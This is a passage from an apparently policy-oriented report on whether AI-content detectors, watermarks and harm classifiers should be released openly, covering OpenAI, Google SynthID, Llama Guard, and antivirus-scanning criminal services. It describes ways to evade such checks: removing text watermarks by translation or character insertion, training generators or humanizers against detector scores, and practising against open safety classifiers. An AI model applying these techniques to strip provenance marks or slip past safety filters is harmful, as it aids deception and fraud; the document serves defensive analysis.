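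OpenAI was more cautious with a classifier for images from its generator DALL·E 3. It had considered metadata, but a screenshot removes metadata, and OpenAI thought a motivated attacker could also evade a watermark. In early tests, the classifier was more than 99% accurate on unmodified images and more than 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping. OpenAI prioritized durability against attackers over public access and acknowledged the trade-off. It also feared that policymakers, journalists and the public would trust the tool too much.

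In May 2024, OpenAI invited research laboratories and research-oriented journalism non-profits to apply for access to its classifier for DALL·E 3 images. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the classifier identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other AI generators, since it was built to detect images from OpenAI's own model. Anyone who took a negative result to mean "not AI" would often have been wrong, which supports the fear that the public would place too much trust in a detector.

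OpenAI had also developed a text watermark but withheld it. In an August 2024 update to the same announcement, it described the watermark as highly accurate and effective even against paraphrasing. People could still remove it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking the chatbot to put a special character between words and then deleting the character. The company also worried that the watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in 10,000 would still flag 1,000 of every 10 million.

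Two years later, in May 2026, OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images and launched a public detector that looks for the watermark and for signed metadata, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In July it added audio and let other companies' software query the detector directly. The detector now accepts images, audio files and PDFs. If it finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed the marks. In October, OpenAI announced that it was extending the work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

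The public tool gives an attacker less to learn from than the 2024 classifier would have, because the attacker can't use it to train an unmarked generator to make more realistic pictures. It could still help someone strip or forge OpenAI's marks.

### Google's staged access

Google's *SynthID Detector* announcement describes a portal that checks images, audio, video and text for Google's watermark. Google gave it to early testers first, put journalists, media professionals and researchers on a waiting list, and planned to broaden access later. According to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication, by 2026 testers and fact-checking journalists had a dashboard, and anyone could give an image or video to Google's chatbot Gemini and ask whether AI had made it.

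The portal marks the parts of an image or recording where it finds the watermark. This helps a journalist see which part of a picture someone has altered, but it would also help an attacker find the parts they still need to change. Token scores for text watermarks pose the same problem. It therefore makes sense to give experts the detailed result and the public a simpler one, whether or not security was Google's reason.

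Several companies now use the same watermarking technology. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. One checking tool could eventually cover much of what people see online. But if the companies' watermarks are similar enough, a remover trained on one might also work on the others.

### Why companies release harm classifiers

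Developers have been much more willing to release harm classifiers. Meta published the weights of Llama Guard in 2023, and Inan and colleagues encouraged other researchers to develop and adapt it. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard under a licence that allows anyone to modify it and use it commercially. OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss-safeguard, which it designed to let developers apply and revise their own content policies.

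OpenAI has withheld the weights of an image detector but published those of a harm classifier. The tools have different users. A newsroom may check a few pictures a day through a website, but a chatbot company may have to screen every message, often without sending private conversations to a competitor. The company may also want to retrain the classifier for its own product, which requires the weights.

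### Two arguments about access

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021), argue that detectors become easier to circumvent as they become more accessible. They consulted people from universities, platforms, news organisations and civil society, and concluded that no single approach is best. The choice depends largely on the likely attackers, who range from amateurs to well-funded organisations.

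Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), ask when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Publication does less harm if attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway, and more good if an adequate defence exists and defenders can put it in place. Publishing a software flaw often favours the defence, because the software's maker can patch it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this may not be true of AI research.

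The argument made by Leibowicz and colleagues mostly favours publishing an open harm classifier such as Llama Guard. Withholding it would do little to stop an attacker seeking harmful replies from a chatbot, who can use an ordinary language model as the judge. Publishing it gives defenders a filter that some could not afford to build. The dilemma that the researchers describe applies mainly to companies that use the public version unchanged as their only filter, because an attacker can practise on an exact copy. A company can reduce this risk by retraining its copy or adding a private check.

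The case for publishing the weights of an image detector is weaker. The weights give attackers gradients, which are much more useful for images than for text, and RealGen shows that developers can use such detectors to improve a generator's pictures. Many of the people who most need the detector, such as local reporters, can't easily run it from its weights. The owner also can't easily patch the detector once other people have copies. However, publishing the weights lets outside researchers examine the detector closely, as Carlini and Farid did. An owner could get much of that benefit by giving the weights to selected researchers and letting the public use the detector through a website. Researchers who weren't selected, who might include some of the harshest critics, still couldn't examine the weights.

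A paid text detector is easier to patch, because the owner can update it for every customer at once. Charging for access does little to keep attackers out, though, because buying enough scores to train an evasive model costs so little. Most students could not carry out such an attack, but one skilled person can sell a humanizer to thousands of them, and the owner then faces a capable attacker even though nearly all the users are amateurs. Returning a verdict instead of a precise score would slow that person down. Teachers would lose little, because they should not treat the difference between 91% and 94% as meaningful.

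Any advantage from moving first also belongs mainly to the owner of a hosted detector, because an open one stays a fixed target.

### Criminals who tested against antivirus software

Most evidence that attackers can train against content detectors comes from researchers who built the attacks themselves. The clearest evidence of criminals tuning a product against detectors comes from malware.

Scan4You, which operated from at least 2009 until 2016, let customers upload a file and see which antivirus programs detected it. A malware author could keep changing the file and scanning it again until no program detected it. According to the US Department of Justice, one customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from American shops. In 2018 a federal court in Virginia sentenced one of the operators, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison.

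The same year, a British court jailed Goncalo Esteves, who sold tools for disguising malware and ran a similar scanning service where customers could test the result. In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut down another such service, AVCheck.

These cases show that criminals will pay for detector verdicts and use them to improve a product, but not that anyone trained a generator with those verdicts as a reward. A malware author who changes a file and rescans it is searching for one version that passes, and has to search again once antivirus companies detect that version.

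Legitimate scanning services share suspicious files with antivirus companies, so a criminal who uses one may expose the malware before using it. Scan4You's main selling point was its promise not to share anything. The EU code's deletion rule protects honest users, such as a journalist with an unpublished photograph, but it gives attackers much the same assurance. A company could let users choose whether to share their submissions, but an attacker would presumably decline.

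### The missing evidence on humanizers and deepfakes

No comparable court case or published investigation appears to show that a humanizer seller trained its product on a detector's scores. On the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used, seven commercial detectors rated one humanizer's output as almost certainly human. This suggests that the seller may have trained against detectors, but it could have gotten the same ratings by generating several versions and keeping the best, or by using a base model whose output detectors already tend to miss.

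The blogger trentmkelly came closer to real use by training models against two commercial services, but this was an experiment rather than a product. OpenAI warned in 2023 that people could optimise against its web page, but did not report that anyone had done so.

The public evidence is even thinner for deepfake fraud, and many fraudsters may not need to evade a detector. The committee's analysis of SB 1000 describes a company in Hong Kong that lost $25.6 million after a video call in which everyone except the victim was fake. Nothing in that account suggests that the fakes had to fool a detector as well as an employee. Training generators against detectors would matter more for fraud against banks and identity-checking services that screen faces or voices automatically.

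The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such training is rare. Sellers have good reason to hide how their products work, and an attacker who has downloaded a detector leaves no queries for anyone to find. Owners of hosted detectors have a better chance of finding such training, since it would probably appear in their records as thousands of similar requests from a few accounts, with a rising share that passes. They could publish counts of these patterns without revealing anyone's text, if privacy rules let them keep enough of the record.
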